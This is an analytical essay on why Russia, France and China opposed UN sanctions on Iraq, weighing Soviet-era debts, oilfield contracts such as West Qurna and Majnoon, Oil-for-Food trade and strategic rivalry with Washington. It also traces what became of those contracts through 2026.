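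Unpaid interest probably explains most of the difference. At a little under 5 percent a year, $5 billion at the end of 1990 grows to $7.8 billion by the summer of 2000. The Paris Club's totals for Iraq left out interest on late payments, which would account for its much lower figure. Governments also had a reason to quote the higher number, since creditors expected to forgive part of the debt and would start bargaining from the total they had claimed.

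In his letter, Ivanov also estimated Russia's losses from the sanctions at more than $22.7 billion. He put trade between the two countries in the late 1980s at $2 billion a year, which comes to $20 billion over ten years. The $22.7 billion therefore looks like lost sales, and the lost profit must have been much smaller. Some of the earlier trade was also in weapons that Iraq bought on credit and had not paid for.

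Russia could not collect the debt while the UN controlled Iraq's oil income, because the Programme set nothing aside for older debts. Russia had voted for those controls. It had also voted for resolution 687, in which the Council told Iraq to keep up its payments on foreign debt but excluded debts from before August 1990 from the compensation fund.

But ending the sanctions would not have guaranteed repayment, because Iraq had other creditors and a ruined economy to rebuild. The debts also don't explain governments' behavior well. In Ingber's list, Italy was owed $10.8 billion, more than twice as much as Russia, and the United States was owed $2 billion. The debt gave Russia a reason to want Iraq to earn money freely, but many countries had the same reason and did not lead a campaign against the sanctions.

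### West Qurna and the other oil contracts

The oilfields were potentially worth more. In March 1997 a Russian group led by Lukoil, the country's largest private oil company, signed a production-sharing agreement for part of West Qurna, a giant field in southern Iraq. Under such an agreement, a company pays to develop a field in return for part of the oil. Lukoil took 68.5 percent of the project, and two Russian state companies, Zarubezhneft and Machinoimport, took 3.25 percent each. An Iraqi state company held the remaining 25 percent.

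Ingber's compilation for the Washington Institute valued the agreement at about $4 billion and put the field's reserves at 7 to 8 billion barrels. Much of the $4 billion was probably investment the partners would have to make, so it is a poor guide to what Russia would earn. The partners planned to produce 600,000 barrels a day, and at that output each dollar of profit per barrel would have earned them about $220 million a year.

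The agreement also required the Russian side to spend $200 million while the sanctions were still in place and to lend Iraq $100 million for equipment. Lukoil risked breaching the sanctions if it invested on schedule, but would break the contract if it waited. It mostly waited, which gave Iraq grounds to cancel at any time. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that followed Russian politics, reported an Iraqi official's warning that Lukoil could lose its contracts if Moscow did not work more effectively on Iraq's behalf.

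Iraq offered Russian companies much more than West Qurna. By late 1997 they were negotiating over North Rumaila, Luhais, Suba and Rafidain, and two of the companies had signed a joint drilling venture. *Regime Strategic Intent* reports that in April 2001 Zarubezhneft and Tatneft, an oil company from the Russian republic of Tatarstan, won an $11.1 billion contract to drill in three fields. That figure may be too high, because it is nearly three times the reported value of West Qurna, which is a lot for drilling work. In 2002 Iraq negotiated a ten-year exploration contract with Russian firms but did not sign it.

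Some reported totals were even larger. The Duelfer report mentions a $12 billion deal that Russia's energy minister went to Baghdad to discuss in March 1997, the same month as the Lukoil agreement, and the Jamestown Foundation cited Russian reports of energy deals worth up to $20 billion. Adding these figures together would be a mistake because they mix signed contracts with plans and probably overlap.

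Companies from other countries wanted Iraqi oil too. Ingber found that British Petroleum and nine American companies, including Exxon, Mobil and Chevron, had contacted Iraq about its fields. Russia's position was different because its companies had signed contracts with Saddam Hussein's government, and a new government might not recognize them. British intelligence analysts made this point in a September 2002 assessment that the Iraq Inquiry published. For the companies to profit from the contracts, the sanctions had to end while Saddam Hussein was still in power, which Madeleine Albright had ruled out in 1997.

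### The trade under the Oil-for-Food Programme

Russian companies contracted to buy about $19.3 billion of oil under the Programme, roughly 30 percent of everything Iraq sold. The Duelfer report gives 32 percent. Russia already led in Ingber's list from late 1997, where its companies held contracts for 36.7 million barrels, about 30 percent of the total and more than twice as much as those of Turkey, the next country.

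The $19.3 billion was what the companies agreed to pay into the UN account, so their profit was only the difference between that price and what they resold the oil for. The Duelfer report puts Lukoil's profit at nearly $10 million on more than 65 million barrels, or about 15 cents a barrel. At the Programme's average price of about $19 a barrel, Russian companies bought roughly a billion barrels. If they all earned Lukoil's margin, they made about $150 million in total, and even three times that margin would have brought them less than half a billion dollars over six years. These estimates exclude any profit on the goods Russian firms sold to Iraq under the Programme.

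Many of the Russian buyers were middlemen. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that companies from the United States and elsewhere financed and bought a substantial part of the oil that Iraq had sold on paper to Russians. Zarubezhneft, the largest Russian buyer, contracted for over 168 million barrels. Alfa Eco, a private trading company, took 106 million, and Machinoimport took 87 million. Some of Russia's share of the oil went to political parties and officials, which helps explain why a trade with thin margins could have influential supporters.

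The Russian government was closely involved. At the start of each six-month phase, its energy ministry usually drew up a list of Russian buyers and sent it to Baghdad. The foreign ministry promoted Russian companies, and Iraqi officials recalled that the Russian ambassador met Tariq Aziz almost every week. Russian officials told the inquiry that the two countries had made no formal trade or cooperation agreement during the sanctions. This is hard to reconcile with the cooperation agreement that Russia reportedly signed in September 1994, unless the Russian government regarded it as only a statement of intent.

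This trade did not give Russia a strong reason to end the sanctions. British intelligence thought in 2002 that the existing arrangements gave Russia a privileged commercial position. Russian companies might have lost some of that business in an open market where Iraq no longer needed votes in the Security Council. Anyone who wanted to protect the trade had more reason to keep Baghdad happy than to change the system. John Sawers, a senior British official, told the Iraq Inquiry that when Britain and the United States proposed smart sanctions in 2001, Iraq threatened to cut off Russia's contracts if Russia agreed to them.

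Russia also stood to lose export revenue if Iraq produced enough extra oil to lower the world price. Russia exported more than 3 million barrels a day in 2000, so each dollar off the price would have cost it over $1 billion a year. In September 2000 Yuri Shafranik, a former Russian energy minister, said high oil prices had largely sustained the state budget for two years. The Jamestown Foundation quoted him as warning that Russia's good budgets would soon be over if it did not "work intelligently with Iraqi oil and with Iraq".

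The danger was long-term, because Resolution 1284 had already removed the ceiling on Iraq's oil sales and new fields would take years to develop. A large Iraqi recovery could eventually have cost the Russian treasury more than the whole Soviet-era debt was worth. A share in the new fields would have offset some of the loss, mainly for Lukoil and its partners.

### Primakov, Kosovo and the Duma

Russia also wanted influence. The Jamestown Foundation described Moscow as Saddam Hussein's foremost defender at the UN and thought Moscow saw close ties with Baghdad as a way to regain the influence the Soviet Union once had in the Persian Gulf.

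Yevgeny Primakov, foreign minister from January 1996 to September 1998 and then prime minister until May 1999, was the main advocate of this policy. He spoke Arabic and had known Saddam Hussein since working as a journalist in the Middle East. In 1990 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had sent him to Baghdad to try to prevent the war over Kuwait. As foreign minister, Primakov argued for a "multipolar" world in which several major powers would balance the United States. The Security Council suited this aim because Russia still had its veto there, even though its army and economy had shrunk. If Washington could bomb Iraq or keep it under sanctions without regard for the other permanent members, the veto would give Russia less influence.

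This motive explains some of Russia's conduct better than commerce does. Sergei Lavrov spent much of 1998 making sure that no resolution could serve as permission to use force, which did not directly benefit Lukoil. Mediating in November 1997 also gave Russia a role in a crisis that the United States had expected to manage. But this motive cannot explain how the dissent began. Russia was already asking for an end to the sanctions in 1994, when Primakov ran the foreign intelligence service and the foreign minister was Andrei Kozyrev, whom many Russians considered too friendly to the West.

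In March 1999 Primakov was flying to Washington for talks when he learned that NATO was about to bomb Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and he had his plane turn back over the Atlantic. The war hardened Russia's attitude, but Russia had by then been opposing the sanctions for at least five years, so the war can't explain why that opposition began.

The dispute over the use of force continued after Primakov left office. On 14 August 2000, two days after the date on Ivanov's letter about debts and losses, his ministry issued a statement on American and British missile attacks in southern Iraq. Russia had the statement circulated to the Council (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 15 August 2000 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, 2000). Russia pressed its commercial and political complaints in the same week, and nothing suggests that it saw them as alternatives.

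At home, the government faced pressure from the Duma, the lower house of parliament. The Communists, who were the largest party there after the December 1995 election, and Vladimir Zhirinovsky's nationalists openly sided with Iraq. Iraq welcomed their support. Press reports cited by the Independent Inquiry Committee describe Russian members of parliament receiving a "red-carpet welcome" in December 1997 and an Iraqi vice-president thanking the Duma's speaker in March 2001.

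The constitution left foreign policy to the president, so the Duma could not order him to break the sanctions, but it could make other business harder. After the bombing of Iraq in December 1998, it postponed a vote on START II, a treaty with the United States to cut nuclear weapons. Both parties also received Iraqi oil allocations, so even their pressure was not purely ideological. But defending Iraq against Washington was popular with their voters, and they probably would have done it without the oil.

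### Why Russia's support had limits

The Iraq Survey Group judged that commercial interests gave Russia a motive to support Iraq, but its political and strategic interests "set limits to that support". In the group's view, Iraq's attempt to buy Russian help produced mixed results at best.

Russia's votes against Iraq in 1997 and 1998 suggest that friendship with Iraq was not its first priority. So do its arms sales to Iran, which Saddam Hussein considered Iraq's main enemy.

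Russia's financial needs also limited its support. It depended on Western loans in the 1990s and defaulted on part of its own debt in August 1998. It owed Paris Club governments about $40 billion, mostly Soviet-era debt, or about five times what Iraq owed Russia. Good relations with its creditors were worth more to Russia than any payment Iraq could make, at least until oil prices recovered.

Dividing Russia's motives into commerce and strategy is therefore a little too neat. Russia had a strategic reason to side with Iraq when Primakov wanted to check American power, and a strategic reason not to when it needed American goodwill. It also had commercial reasons on both sides, because of the oil price and the Western loans. The Duelfer report is strong evidence of what Iraq was trying to buy, but weaker evidence of what the Russian government was thinking, because its investigators had Iraqi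 documents and could question the people who had handed out the contracts.

Russians disagreed about what they wanted. The Carnegie Endowment's *Russian Support for Military Action Against Iraq* (September 2002) noted this lack of consensus but warned that it did not mean Russia was ready to support an American attack. Alexei Arbatov, a Duma member and arms control specialist, said that nobody would want to do "this dirty work for the Americans" in Iraq. Vladimir Putin, president since 2000, took a similar position after the invasion. According to MEED, he supported the American campaign against terrorism but held that the use of force abroad needed UN approval.

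### What became of the debt and the contracts

Iraq cancelled Lukoil's West Qurna contract in December 2002, three months before the invasion, saying that the company had failed to start work. Iraq may also have been angry that Lukoil had been seeking assurances that its contract would survive a change of government, or that Russia had voted in November for resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. But in January 2003 Iraq signed oil agreements with two other Russian companies, so it seems to have been punishing Lukoil, or warning Moscow, while keeping something to offer Russia.

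Years of Russian diplomacy in the Council had therefore not protected Russia's best-known contract even while Saddam Hussein was in power. His fall ended any remaining chance of reviving it on the old terms, and later Iraqi governments refused to recognize it.

After the sanctions ended, Russia agreed in negotiations to forgive most of Iraq's debt, and it recovered only a small part of its money. In December 2003 James Baker, a former American secretary of state, visited Moscow and other capitals to ask creditors to forgive much of what Iraq owed. The Paris Club agreed in November 2004 to cancel 80 percent of Iraq's debt to its members. Russia settled its own claim in February 2008, almost five years after the sanctions ended, and wrote off about $12 billion of a debt that had grown with interest to nearly $13 billion. Russian officials hoped that the settlement would help their companies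 in Iraq.

Lukoil did get back into West Qurna. In December 2009 it won an auction for West Qurna-2, the part of the field it had expected to develop under the 1997 agreement. The service contract it signed early the next year covered its costs and paid a fixed fee of $1.15 per barrel, but gave it no share of the oil in the ground. Commercial production began in March 2014. Lukoil eventually held 75 percent of the project, and the field's capacity reached about 480,000 barrels a day, according to the Rudaw Research Center's *The Vulnerability of the Iraqi Energy Sector amid Shifting Great-Power Rivalries* (2025). In 2021 the field earned Lukoil about $590 million before interest, taxes and depreciation, so one good year there may have been worth more than all of the Russian oil trade under the Programme.

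Lukoil lost the field because of sanctions on Russia. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the company to reduce Moscow's income for its war in Ukraine. Iraq stopped its cash and crude payments to Lukoil, and the company declared force majeure, saying that events outside its control prevented it from fulfilling the contract. Middle East Forum's *The Lukoil-West Qurna-2 Case Exposes Iraq’s Strategic Vulnerabilities* dates the handover to two Iraqi state companies to 10 November 2025. The Rudaw Research Center still described Lukoil as the operator a month later, so the change may have been less abrupt. By September 2026 MEED's *Chevron signs technical consultancy deal for Iraq oil field* (2026) listed Lukoil as the field's previous operator.

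In late November 2026 an American-led group of investors, including a lender owned by the US government, agreed to buy Lukoil's energy business outside Russia. Veiga (2026) reported in *US-led consortium agrees to acquire assets from Russian oil company Lukoil* that the group would pay with restricted shares in Lukoil and other Russian companies, which avoids sending cash to Russia. The sale covers operations in 11 countries, but it is unclear whether Lukoil still has any rights at West Qurna-2 to sell.

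Iraq had already chosen Chevron for West Qurna 2, the field that Saddam Hussein promised to Lukoil in 1997. It signed a confidentiality agreement with Chevron on 1 July 2026, after its new prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, had promised priority to American firms (Mahmoud 2026, *Iraq signs non-disclosure deal with Chevron to assess West Qurna 2 oilfield*). In October Chevron committed $200 million as an advance on its signing bonus and received exclusive negotiating rights (Van Heuvelen 2026, *Chevron commits $200 million toward West Qurna 2 contract*). The Iraqi Oil Ministry said in early November that the two sides had reached agreement and expected to sign before the end of the year (Lee 2026, *Chevron and Iraq Near Deal on West Qurna 2 Contract*).

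## Was France after oil, or resisting Washington?

Iraq owed France almost as much as it owed Russia, and it had promised French companies two oilfields that together held more oil than West Qurna. France also disliked following the United States in the Middle East. Either motive could explain why France wanted the sanctions to end, but they don't easily explain why it backed an American and British plan for Iraq in 2001, after Baghdad had threatened to punish it for doing so.

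### Arms, oil and debt before 1990

French companies had been in Iraqi oil since the 1920s. According to *Total in Iraq* (Marcel, 2003), French investors founded Total in 1924 to take over their government's 23.8 percent share of what became the Iraq Petroleum Company, which discovered the Kirkuk field in 1927. Iraq nationalised the company in 1972, but France fared unusually well. French politicians and businessmen kept favorable access to Iraqi oil and greatly increased their sales of weapons and advanced technology, as *Franco-Iraqi relations and Fifth Republic foreign policy, 1958-1990* (Styan, 1999) explains.

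Those sales included a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. The Washington Times (2004) noted that Iraq's Mirage F-1 fighters came from Dassault and its Gazelle helicopters from Aerospatiale, both French manufacturers. Alcatel built the telephone network, and French contractors built Baghdad's international airport. Jacques Chirac was personally involved in this trade. As prime minister in 1975, he received Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's second-in-command, and showed him a French nuclear research center.

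Iraq's war with Iran increased both its trade with France and its unpaid bills. At the end of 1990 Iraq owed France $4.7 billion, according to the Washington Institute. Like Russia, France could not collect what it was owed while the UN controlled Iraq's oil income.

Styan attributes the continuity of French policy partly to state ownership of the oil, defense and aircraft industries, and partly to a small elite of businessmen, politicians and civil servants who saw French interests similarly. The policy survived the Socialists' arrival in power in 1981. If he is right, asking whether commerce or strategy drove France is a little artificial, since the same people managed both. But state ownership mattered less by the time of the sanctions dispute. The government privatised Elf Aquitaine, the national oil company, in 1994.

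### Majnoon and Nahr Umar

Total returned to Baghdad in May 1991, about three months after the war over Kuwait, to discuss the Nahr Umar field. Elf began talks about Majnoon the same year. The Washington Institute lists Majnoon's reserves at 7 billion barrels and Nahr Umar's at 6 billion. The two companies merged in 2000, so one firm, TotalFinaElf (later renamed Total), held both promises.

In 1995 the analysts Roger Diwan and Fareed Mohamedi, writing for MERIP, conservatively estimated that the two fields could produce 1 million barrels a day. That would have almost doubled Elf and Total's worldwide oil production and brought them level with the largest American firms. Each dollar of profit per barrel would have come to about $365 million a year. The fields would have mattered a great deal to Elf and Total, but the profits would have been very small compared with a French economy that produced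 about $1.4 trillion a year.

In late 1997 a director-general at Iraq's oil ministry said that Elf and Total were "on the verge of signing". The companies confirmed that Iraq had promised them the fields, but said they would not sign a deal until the sanctions ended. They therefore avoided the conflict Lukoil faced between its contract and the sanctions, but they also had no contract that a later Iraqi government might have to honor. Faucon and Gauthier-Villars (2003) reported for Dow Jones that the company had done six years of preparatory work on the fields and still had no guarantee of getting them.

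General fear of Washington does not explain this caution, because in September 1997 Total signed a $2 billion contract to develop Iran's South Pars gas field, in defiance of an American law that threatened to penalise foreign investors in Iranian energy. France rejected that law as an attempt to impose American policy on other countries, but it had voted for the UN sanctions on Iraq. Total also had little to lose by waiting, because it could not have legally exported oil from a new Iraqi field on its own account.

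Unlike Russia, France stood to gain from the lower oil prices that an Iraqi recovery could bring. It imported nearly all its oil, around 2 million barrels a day, so each $1 drop in the world price per barrel would have saved it roughly $700 million a year. But the United States, which imported several times as much, would have saved more and still defended the sanctions.

Valerie Marcel argues that Paris gave Total no undue diplomatic support. By her account, the French government had wider interests in Iraq, and Total had realised that it would need some distance from the government to have a role there after Saddam Hussein. As part of her evidence, she notes that the many scandals over Elf's corrupt dealings in Africa had revealed nothing about Iraq. This is weak evidence, because the Iraqi fields had only been promised and there was less to investigate. But her view fits the companies'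 refusal to sign.

### What France earned under the Programme

While they waited for the fields, French companies contracted for about $4.4 billion of Iraqi oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme, second only to Russian companies, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee. China ranks second, with $4.9 billion, if purchases by a Chinese state company's London subsidiary are included. Two oil companies, Total and SOCAP, accounted for 74 percent of the French purchases. French buyers' profits were far smaller. The Duelfer report's figures for Lukoil imply a profit of about 15 cents a barrel, but the Independent Inquiry Committee found that a Lukoil subsidiary resold the oil from one contract for a margin of only 3 cents a barrel. At those rates, French buyers would have made between about $7 million and $35 million.

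Selling goods to Iraq was probably worth more. Between December 1996 and June 2000 French firms won over $3.5 billion of contracts, about 15 percent of the market, according to the French Senate's *L'Irak en danger*, a report by senators in a France-Iraq friendship group who visited Baghdad in June 2001. Peugeot shipped about 5,000 cars between 1998 and 2002, and Alcatel won nearly $75 million of work, mainly repairing the telephone network it had built. The trade was legal, and British companies took part in it too, as a British minister, Peter Hain, told a member of parliament who asked about French dealings with Iraq in November 2000 (Hansard (2000)). It was also a small part of France's economy, with sales to Iraq of €660 million in 2001, roughly 0.2 percent of French exports.

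French officials still cared about trade with Iraq. Baghdad's preference for French firms was so well established that foreign traders pretended to be French. Vitol, a trading company based in Switzerland, bought oil as "Vitol France", a company that did not exist. In October 1998, according to Iraqi correspondence that the Independent Inquiry Committee obtained, a French official who dealt with sanctions complained to an Iraqi official in Paris that American and British companies were exploiting the preference by signing contracts through offices in France. He attached a list of suspects. Iraq's vice-president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, then ordered ministries to check where such companies were registered.

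The complaint suggests that commerce played some part in French policy. A French official knew that Iraq was rewarding France, and he wanted the reward to go to real French companies. But the complaint does not show that France adopted its policy to earn the reward.

### Chirac's Arab policy and Védrine's "hyperpower"

The political explanation begins with Charles de Gaulle. France had been Israel's main arms supplier in the 1950s, but de Gaulle ended the close relationship after the Six Day War of 1967 and sought better relations with Arab states, according to the French Senate's *France and Europe in the Middle East*. Styan puts more weight on commerce, finding that by the mid-1960s trade with Arab countries already mattered more to France than its links with Israel.

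Chirac, a Gaullist, became president in May 1995, and in a speech at Cairo University the next April he promised to make Arab policy an essential part of French foreign policy. But French dissent over Iraq began before he took office. In January 1995 Alain Juppé, then foreign minister, met in Paris with Tariq Aziz, the first Iraqi minister France had officially received since the war. France also opened a diplomatic office in the Romanian embassy in Baghdad. The Independent reported that Iraqis took these steps as a sign that sanctions might soon ease. It also reported that French companies had tentative oil deals.

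Diwan and Mohamedi called a purely economic reading of French policy "simplistic". In their account, French officials feared Islamic fundamentalism in the Middle East and North Africa, but their greatest fear was that Iraq would break up and Iran would benefit. The officials thought inspectors could keep Saddam Hussein under control without an embargo. They also wanted a voice in the region again, and their political resentment was partly about business, because American and British firms had taken most of the contracts to rebuild Kuwait.

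Hubert Védrine, foreign minister from 1997 to 2002, served in a Socialist-led government that shared power with Chirac. He called the United States a "hyperpower" because its dominance extended beyond military force to the economy, technology and culture. He said the word was a description, not an insult, but he also argued that other countries needed strong international institutions to balance such a power. The historian Frédéric Bozo titled the prologue of *A History of the Iraq Crisis* "Faced with a Hyperpower". According to the Wilson Center's summary of the book, the quarrel over the 2003 invasion revealed transatlantic tensions that had been building since the end of the Cold War.

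France's gradual withdrawal from the no-fly patrols fits this explanation well. In September 1996 it refused to patrol an area that Washington had just added to the southern zone. It left the northern patrols at the end of that year and the southern ones after the bombing of December 1998. Leaving did not directly win any French company a contract, although Aziz cited France's absence from the patrols in its favor when he met the senators in 2001.

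### The argument that endless sanctions gave Iraq no reason to comply

French politicians also thought American policy was defeating its own purpose. The senators' report quotes René Mangin, a member of the National Assembly who wrote a parliamentary report on UN sanctions in 2001. In his account, once the United States used the sanctions to try to remove Saddam Hussein, Iraq had no prospect of relief and stopped accepting inspections it found humiliating. The bombing that followed left the Council with no inspectors.

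Some American scholarship now supports part of this argument, which does not depend on trusting Iraq. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2021) draws on newly available archives to argue that Washington missed at least two chances to hold Iraq to account while easing hardship for its civilians, and that this failure did lasting damage to American interests.

The evidence from inside Saddam Hussein's government is mixed. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the chapter of the Duelfer report on Iraqi strategy, concludes that his main goal from 1991 to 2003 was to end the sanctions while keeping his government secure, and that he cooperated with inspectors to win support for this. A credible offer of relief might have worked for a time. But the chapter also concludes that he wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that he let others think he still had some because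 he feared Iran. Clearer terms might have brought the inspectors back sooner, but France would have had to keep monitoring strict for many years while Iraq sold oil freely and French companies worked in its largest fields.

### Where the two explanations can be tested

The smart sanctions plan of 2001 was a test of both explanations. Under the plan, most civilian goods could enter Iraq freely, and the 661 Committee would review only items on a list. If France was acting mainly for its oil companies, it should have avoided angering Baghdad whenever it had little to lose by doing so. If it was acting mainly to resist Washington, it should have opposed American proposals even when they moved towards its own position.

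Iraq rejected the plan and warned France of serious consequences for supporting it. On 27 June 2001 the senators passed the warning on to Védrine. They wrote that French support would cause a serious crisis with Iraq and that they were bound to be concerned about the harm to French companies. Around that time France agreed with the United States, Britain and China on the list of goods.

Védrine replied on 8 August that French policy had not changed, that Resolution 1284 drew largely on French ideas, and that Iraq's demand for an unconditional end to sanctions was unacceptable. He said some American ideas for the new plan matched France's concerns. He wanted French companies to keep their position in Iraq, but not if it meant departing from the principles of French policy. Russia had already blocked the plan by then, so he risked nothing by writing the letter. France's agreement to the list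 in June is better evidence, because the Iraqi threat still stood at the time.

Even so, the plan could help French exporters. Lynch (2001) reported in the Washington Post article *Iraq Uses Its Buying Power As Leverage* that France and China got the list drastically shortened, partly to free the sale of computers and telecommunications equipment. Alcatel had more than $73 million of such contracts pending. France was risking Baghdad's favor, but it was also trying to remove the controls that held up its sales.

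Commerce seems to have influenced the details of French policy more than its direction. The wish to resist Washington also explains only part of that policy. France objected when the United States bombed Iraq without a new Security Council decision, or kept sanctions in place to bring down the Iraqi government. But when Washington brought the Council a plan to relax restrictions on civilian trade, France helped negotiate it.

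France's position on the 2003 invasion is harder to explain by oil. Total had no signed contract with Saddam Hussein's government, so the safest way for France to protect Total's claim to the fields might have been to join the American side. An Iraqi opposition source told Faucon and Gauthier-Villars that French diplomats had asked exiled leaders to respect France's business interests if the government fell. A French spokesman confirmed routine meetings with the opposition but knew of no discussion of business. Chirac opposed the war anyway, a position that Styan (2006), in *France and Iraq*, regards as consistent with decades of French policy.

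### Why French trade fell after 2000

French companies lost ground as buyers of Iraqi oil and as suppliers of goods to Iraq at about the same time, but for partly different reasons. The table combines the Independent Inquiry Committee's ranking of oil buyers with the senators' figures for import contracts.

| Phase of the Programme | France's rank among oil buyers | French share of Iraq's import contracts |
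|---|---|---|
| III to VII (Dec 1997–June 2000) | Second | About 15% (average since Dec 1996) |
| VIII (June–Dec 2000) | Fourth | 6% |
| IX (Dec 2000–July 2001) | Below fifth | 3% |

Surcharges are the main reason French oil purchases fell. In September 2000 Iraq began to demand an illegal payment on every barrel, outside the UN account. Total and SOCAP stopped buying directly from Iraq after phase VIII. Over the next six months Iraq was desperate for customers of any nationality who would pay the surcharge, and companies from Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Malaysia and Italy moved up the list of buyers. Chinese companies also dropped out of the top five in that period, although China had not angered Baghdad, which suggests that Iraq was not simply punishing France.

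Iraq may have begun to favour France less a little earlier. It had previously put France second when allocating oil, but from mid-1999 it allocated more to Chinese buyers than to French ones. French companies were still the second-largest buyers until June 2000, so they lost little from the change.

Political punishment explains more of the fall in French exports to Iraq. Lynch cites UN records showing that Iraq's purchases from France dropped from $616 million in the first half of 2000 to $310 million in the second. He attributes the cut to France's opposition to the surcharges and its training of UN weapons inspectors. Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Mohammed Douri, said openly that the French would certainly benefit if they took "a positive position in the Security Council".

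France's support for smart sanctions cannot have started this decline, because the Bush administration, which proposed the plan, took office only in January 2001. The French senators made the same point and attributed much of the loss to a deliberate shift towards Arab suppliers. By August 2001 Egypt, Jordan, Syria and the United Arab Emirates together had 40 percent of the market. Smart sanctions then made matters worse for France. In July an Iraqi official said import contracts would go first to Russia and Syria, not France, according to the Jordan Times' *Iraq Gives Priority to Russia* (2001).

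France lost trade more slowly than these figures suggest. Many contracts took two or three years to fulfil, and France still delivered more goods to Iraq than any other country in 2000 and 2001, with 14 percent of the total. Relations had started to improve by the end of October 2001, when Iraq's new foreign minister, Naji Sabri, said he wanted to turn a page with France.

France's opposition to the surcharges had limits. The United States and Britain fought the surcharges by having the 661 Committee set the oil price only after loading, which left buyers less room to pay Iraq on the side. Iraqi exports fell sharply. In June 2002 France proposed a compromise, expressing equal concern about the excessive premiums and the lost exports, according to CASI's *French Proposal For Iraqi Oil Pricing*. An American spokesman later complained that France and Russia had held up action on pricing for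 months.

### France's answer to the Duelfer report

In October 2004, the Duelfer report revived suspicion of French motives. It said Iraq had sought out people who could influence French policy and had given some of them rights to buy oil. It also listed more than 105 million barrels for Total and 93 million for SOCAP, according to DW's *CIA: France, Russia Received Iraqi Largesse* (2004).

The French foreign ministry was "astonished" at the U.S. report. Its spokesman, Hervé Ladsous, objected that the Americans had accused only non-American companies and individuals and had not checked the charges with them or their governments. Jean-Marc de La Sablière, the ambassador to the UN, called the allegations "unacceptable". The New York Sun's *Quai d'Orsay 'Astonished' at U.S. Report* supports part of the complaint, since it says the investigators had found two American recipients but withheld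 their names under privacy law.

The figures for Total and SOCAP were also less damning than they looked, because both were established oil companies buying under UN-approved contracts. The list made this hard to see by naming them alongside politicians with no experience of the oil trade. But the French government's denials did not answer the main charge. A year later the Independent Inquiry Committee, which had Iraqi files and bank records, found that Iraq had explicitly favored French companies and individuals because it regarded France as a friend.

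### What French companies obtained after 2003

Opposing the war at first hurt France financially. In December 2003 the Pentagon limited bidding on 26 reconstruction contracts, worth up to $18.6 billion, to companies from the United States, Iraq and countries that had supported the coalition. French firms could work only as subcontractors. France also had to give up most of the old debt Iraq owed it. It had argued for cancelling about half of Iraq's debt, but in November 2004 it accepted the 80 percent cut agreed by the Paris Club.

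Elf and Total never got what Saddam Hussein had promised them. When Iraq auctioned the Majnoon oil field in December 2009, Total and the China National Petroleum Corporation bid jointly, asking for a fee of $1.75 a barrel. Shell and Malaysia's Petronas won by asking for $1.39. Total got a minority share in a Chinese-led project at Halfaya, another southern field, but never received the contract for Nahr Umar that it had been negotiating since 1991.

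Its largest success came in September 2021, when the company, by then called TotalEnergies, signed an agreement with Iraq worth up to $27 billion. The agreement took effect in 2023 and includes developing Ratawi, a field of about 2 billion barrels that Shell and two Canadian companies had been discussing with Iraq in 1997. TotalEnergies also agreed to build a plant to process gas that oilfields around Basra were burning off. Press reports at the time named Majnoon as one of the fields that would supply it.

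## What did China want from Iraq?

China had less at stake in Iraq than Russia or France, and it said less. Its state companies signed one oil contract, for a field with about an eighth of West Qurna's reserves. Chinese telecommunications firms also sold Iraq equipment, some of it apparently in breach of the sanctions. In the Security Council, China's ambassadors strongly criticised the sanctions and the bombing. But Russia did most of the mediating with Baghdad, and the rival plans of 1999 came mainly from France and Russia.

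### The Al-Ahdab contract

China had been an oil exporter since the 1970s. In 1993 it became a net importer of oil, counting refined products, and by 1996 it was a net importer of crude as well. The government encouraged its oil companies to look for supplies abroad. The largest, the China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), took on projects in Sudan, Kazakhstan and Venezuela at about the time it signed its contract in Iraq.

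That contract was for Al-Ahdab, an oilfield southeast of Baghdad. According to MEES's *Iraq Signs Production Sharing Agreement With China To Develop al-Ahdab Oilfield* (1997), Iraq and China initialled the agreement in August 1996, Iraq's parliament approved it in November, and the two sides signed it in Baghdad on 4 June 1997. The two countries had therefore settled the outline before Iraq sold any oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme.

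CNPC's partner was Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer. Iraqi documents found after the 2003 invasion record a debt to Norinco of nearly $3.1 billion, which Iraq promised to repay in oil. Norinco may have seen the field partly as a way to recover its money, though the 1997 contract reportedly did not mention the debt.

The Washington Institute valued the agreement at $1.2 billion and reported that the two companies had committed at least $660 million to developing the field. MEED's *Iraq approves 3bn oil field deal with China* puts the 1997 deal at $700 million, which may cover only the investment. Al-Ahdab held about 1 billion barrels, and the partners expected to produce 90,000 barrels a day. At that rate, each dollar of profit per barrel would have yielded about $33 million a year, compared with roughly $220 million at West Qurna.

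China had a larger interest in the price of oil. By 2000 it was importing about 1.4 million barrels of crude a day, so each $1 fall in the world price of a barrel would have saved it around $500 million a year. More Iraqi oil on the market would have helped China no matter which companies produced it. As with France, this interest is weak evidence of why China opposed the sanctions, because the United States shared it.

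Iraq held out the prospect of more oil fields. By late 1997 CNPC was negotiating over Luhais, Suba, Halfaya and a block in the western desert, while the state trading company Sinochem and Norinco were discussing Rafidain. Russian companies were discussing Luhais, Suba and Rafidain at the same time. Iraq could therefore use the same fields to encourage two permanent members of the Security Council, and neither could be sure of getting them.

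The Chinese companies did not develop Al-Ahdab while the sanctions lasted. Associated Press' *China, Iraq to renegotiate oil agreement on hold since 1997* reports that Beijing was still waiting for the sanctions to end when the 2003 invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein. Lukoil had also mostly waited, but Iraq cancelled its contract in December 2002 and left the Chinese one in place.

### A rising share of Iraqi oil

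Chinese companies could buy Iraqi oil legally without developing a field. Iraq granted companies allocations, which were rights to buy a set quantity of oil that the holder could use or resell. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that from June 1998, the start of the Oil-for-Food Programme's fourth phase, Iraq's leaders gave preference to French, Russian and Chinese companies because their governments were permanent members of the Security Council that wanted the sanctions lifted. Iraq's leaders also stopped direct allocations to American, British and Japanese companies.

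| Phase | China's rank in allocations | China's rank among buyers |
|---|---|---|
| III to V (Dec 1997–May 1999) | Third | Below fifth |
| VI to VIII (May 1999–Dec 2000) | Second | Third |

The gap between the columns in the earlier phases has at least two possible explanations. Chinese holders may have resold their rights to foreign traders. The inquiry's ranking also listed each buyer under the country where it was registered, so purchases by Sinochem's London subsidiary would have appeared as British.

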